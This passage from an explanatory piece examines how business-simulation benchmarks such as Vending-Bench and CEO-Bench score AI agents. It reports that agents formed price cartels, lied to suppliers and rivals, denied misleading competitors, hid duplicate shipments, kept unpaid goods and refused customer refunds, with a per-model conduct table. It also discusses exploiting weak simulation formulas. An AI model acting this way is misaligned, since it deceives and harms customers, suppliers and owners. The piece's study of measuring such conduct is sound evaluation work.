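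These scores measure the quality of rankings, not money, but an agent that bases its stakes on an inflated score will bet too much.

### Suppliers played by a language model

A simulated business has no past results for an agent to remember, but it may reward behaviour that would fail in a real company. Chen and colleagues object that a supplier played by a language model, as in tests like Vending-Bench, can reward unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might offer to buy 10,000 cans next year in return for half price today. A real wholesaler would probably want a contract or a deposit, but a language model might just agree, and nothing would force the agent to buy the cans. The final balance would then partly measure how easily the supplier gives in, and replacing the supplier's model with a newer one could change every score.

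Some of these easy wins may be realistic. In one Vending-Bench 2 run, a supplier matched a price that Claude Opus 5.5 had invented, but human salespeople also match quotes they can't check. An evaluator could measure the effect of these wins by giving each supplier a fixed lowest price and comparing how much the agents earn.

CEO-Bench replaces most such judgements with rules. The program gives each simulated customer a hidden budget and a minimum quality, drawn from the distribution for one of 26 customer groups. The customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price and cancels if no plan remains acceptable, whatever the agent promises. Different parts of the simulation use separate random numbers, so agents that pay for market research discover the same customer groups in the same order, even if their other decisions differ. This makes it easier to attribute a difference between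 two runs to the agents' choices.

A simulation's rules also leave out much of what a company does. In CEO-Bench, the quality of the product is a number that rises with spending on development, so an agent can't invent a feature that customers love or waste a year on one they hate. It can succeed only in ways the designers foresaw, or by finding a weak point in their formulas. A program with fixed prices and steady spending earned more than every agent, which suggests that the simulation may reward a good formula more than good judgement. But Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a company could finish with $2.2 billion, and the program made less than 1% of that. If the estimate is roughly right, better decisions could still earn far more.

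A designer can combine the two approaches by having a language model write the supplier's emails while fixed rules determine the lowest price, the delivery date and whether a promise of future orders affects the terms. The agent still has to negotiate in ordinary language, but it can't talk the supplier into selling at a loss.

### Profit from lies and cartels

An agent can also raise its balance in ways that its owner would not accept. Vending-Bench encourages this by prompting agents to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there in early 2026, asking a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

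The rules do little to discourage such behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a channel for reporting problems to management that sent only an automatic reply and never led to action. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and had no clear penalty.

The table lists average balances from solo runs alongside the conduct that Andon Labs reported in September 2026 from both solo and competitive runs.

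| Model | Mean final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

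The most profitable model, GPT-6 Astra, was also the most honest, so lying is not necessary for a high score. But the models also differ in skill, so the comparison can't rule out that lying increases profits. GPT-6 Astra might have earned even more if it had used false quotes.

Claude Opus 5's cartels can't have contributed to its $11,182 balance, because a solo run has no rivals. Refusing refunds probably adds little. Across six competitive games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, but GPT-5.6 Sol still won. The difference is about $108 a game, which is small compared with the average balances of $7,930 to $10,530 in the competitive games that Andon Labs ran in September. False quotes can add much more, because a lower purchase price increases the profit on every later sale.

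Comparisons of successive Claude models give some support to the idea that good conduct reduces profit. Andon Labs' May 2026 post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reported that Claude Opus 4.8 no longer used most of its predecessors' deceptive practices, though it still did some price-fixing, and that it earned less. However, at maximum effort it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the harness condensed its memory more than twice as often. Forgetting, rather than better conduct, could therefore explain the lower profit. The improvement in conduct did not last. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

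An evaluator could estimate how much an agent gains from misconduct by running the same model with and without a rule against lying and collusion. A lower final balance with the rule would suggest that the misconduct was profitable, as long as the rule did not also make the agent more timid in honest negotiations. Comparing the agent's order sizes and number of offers across the runs would help to check for that timidity.

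Counting lies is difficult too. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This avoids counting honest mistakes as lies, but it can make an agent that forgets what it paid look more honest than one that remembers.

An evaluator can deduct unpaid refunds and the value of goods the agent kept without paying, because a real company would owe that money. A lie to a supplier has no obvious dollar value. If the evaluator sets a fine for lying, an agent may treat it as a business expense and keep lying whenever the lie wins a discount larger than the fine. It is better to report the number of lies separately, next to the balance.
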